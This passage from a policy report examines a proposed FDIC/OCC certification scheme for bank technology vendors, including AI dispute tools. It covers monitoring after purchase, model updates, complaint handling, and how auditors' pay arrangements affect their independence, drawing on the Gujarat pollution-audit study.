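In theory, this gives the bank a reason to shift effort from checking a vendor before the purchase to monitoring it afterwards. *FinReg Focus*, a newsletter from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, suggests that staff could spend more time on the effects on customers, the contract and other questions specific to their bank. If the bank normally spends $40,000 checking a new vendor and the certificate cuts that to $10,000, it saves $30,000. An examiner can now fault the bank only for what it does after the purchase, so the sensible use of that money is monitoring. It would cover most of the $32,500 cost of a year's weekly reviews of rejected claims in the earlier example.

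But the bank would not have to spend the money that way. Under the August 2026 rule on unsafe practices, an examiner from the OCC or the FDIC can probably offer only a non-binding observation when a bank monitors a supplier poorly but no harm has followed. The certificate would remove supervisory pressure at the time of purchase, and the agencies have already reduced it after the purchase, so a bank that cared only about its examiners could save money at both stages.

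Skipping checks before the purchase can also make later checks harder. Rerunning the 300 old disputes after an update takes little work only because staff judged them during the bank's first test. A bank with a certificate could skip that test, and its examiners would accept that. When the first update arrived, the bank would have no judged disputes to test it against and no record of how the old version had performed. It would have to create both, perhaps with two weeks' notice, and would be tempted to let the update through.

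The agencies could avoid this by limiting their promise to facts that are the same for every bank, such as the vendor's finances, its security and how it tests updates. Due diligence would then still include a trial on the bank's own claims. The draft leaves "institution-specific" judgments, including integration, to each bank, which points in this direction. But the passage on examiners has no such exception, and it also covers integration.

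Mittal (2026) argues in an opinion article, *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, that certification cannot account for the specific risks that arise when two companies operate in partnership. In the case of the dispute fault, for example, an assessor could have correctly certified the developer's model and, separately, the vendor's software, because the fault came from combining them.

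### Updates, complaints and suspension

A certificate for "the dispute tool" could stay active after the host replaces the underlying model, but a certificate for the tool running on a particular model version would no longer cover it. The bank would learn that the tool was no longer covered only if it checked the registry or received a notice. The draft does not yet specify how often certificates must be renewed, which changes matter or how banks would be notified.

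Its plans for handling complaints are more promising. RAMP would receive concerns about certified products. If the same concern came up at several banks, BISDO and RAMP would investigate whether the cause was the standard, the assessor's work, the product, a subcontractor or the way banks used the product, and could notify the affected banks. If ten banks saw the same rise in successful appeals, the vendor might be the only thing they had in common, and an inquiry into its subcontractors would soon lead to the model update. This would probably have caught the fault, but only after customers had been wrongly refused.

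Federal agencies might also be able to suspend or withdraw a certificate at once, in rare cases of substantial harm to consumers or an imminent threat to a bank. The draft calls this a circuit breaker, but a bank may keep using a supplier whose certificate is suspended, so refusal letters would keep going out until the bank itself stopped the tool.

### Where the plan stands

In August, *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) described the FDIC's talks with the trade groups as early discussions. Clark Hill expected the FDIC to provide seed funding and mentioned reports that the OCC would join, but found no indication of what the Federal Reserve would do. Federal Reserve examiners might not honour a promise that other agencies had made to a state bank they supervise. The draft also did not settle who would sit on BISDO's board, who would fund it in the long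 run, or how far examiners could rely on a certificate.

On 24 November the American Fintech Council, one of the seven trade groups, announced that it was a founding member of the Third Party Assessment and Standards Council (T-PASC), according to Targeted News Service. *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (Jaeger, 2026) describes T-PASC as a voluntary organisation that aims to streamline assessments of technology suppliers in financial services. Its purpose is close to BISDO's, but the July terms, especially the promise about examiners, may not apply to it. A vendor that advertises a certificate from such a body in 2027 should be able to tell the bank which agencies have agreed to accept it.

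Certification may not stay voluntary in practice if the plan succeeds. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor compares the plan with the PCI Security Standards Council, whose standards the payments industry has widely accepted. Clark Hill asks whether a BISDO certificate could likewise become a requirement. If it did, small vendors would have to pay for one or lose their bank customers.

### Who pays the auditor

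The company under examination pays for most of these assessments, as it does for a SOC 2 report.

| Form of assurance | Who pays | How long it lasts | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certified company | Three years, with yearly visits | The certificate and its scope |
| Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | The supplier, mostly in staff time | Until the supplier's next update | The supplier's answers |
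| AIUC-1 certificate | The vendor | One year, with tests every three months | The certificate, and any results the vendor shares |
| Proposed audits of frontier developers | Probably the developer | From a single audit to continuous checks | Whatever the developer or auditor publishes |
| Audits under the White House accord | The developer | No period set | Whatever the developer shares |
| RAMP certificate | Undecided, but probably the supplier through fees | Undecided | An entry in the registry |

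Critics object that auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to avoid reporting bad news. The allegations against Delve, a compliance start-up, suggest how serious this problem could become. The paying client usually also chooses what the audit covers, so even an honest auditor can produce a flattering result by examining only the easy part.

Evidence from pollution auditing supports the critics. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of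 the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The lesson applies imperfectly to AI, because a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions more easily than it can settle a close card dispute.

BISDO could adopt the same arrangement, since its funding is still undecided. Suppliers' fees would go into a pool, BISDO would assign the assessors, and a second assessor would repeat some of the tests. The draft calls for independence safeguards and quality reviews but does not settle who would choose each supplier's assessor.

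Defenders of shared audits reply that without an audit paid for by the vendor, a small bank would usually have none. A test of 3,000 old disputes costs $75,000 and, if it finds no failures, would put the failure rate at no more than about 0.1 per cent. One small bank would never pay for that, but 100 banks could share the cost at $750 each, either directly or through the vendor's prices. A bank with 50 disputes a week would also need more than a year to collect that many cases. No small bank could buy access to a developer's internal records, but an auditor acting for many customers might get it.

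This reply is convincing about cost and access, but it doesn't answer the objection about independence. The Gujarat experiment does suggest that the vendor need not choose the auditor for a shared audit. A small bank would still have to check whether the shared result holds for its own customers, but judging 50 of its own recent disputes would cost only $1,250. If the tool's true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, it would get two or more wrong in only about one in 840 such checks, so two mistakes would be a good reason to distrust the certificate.
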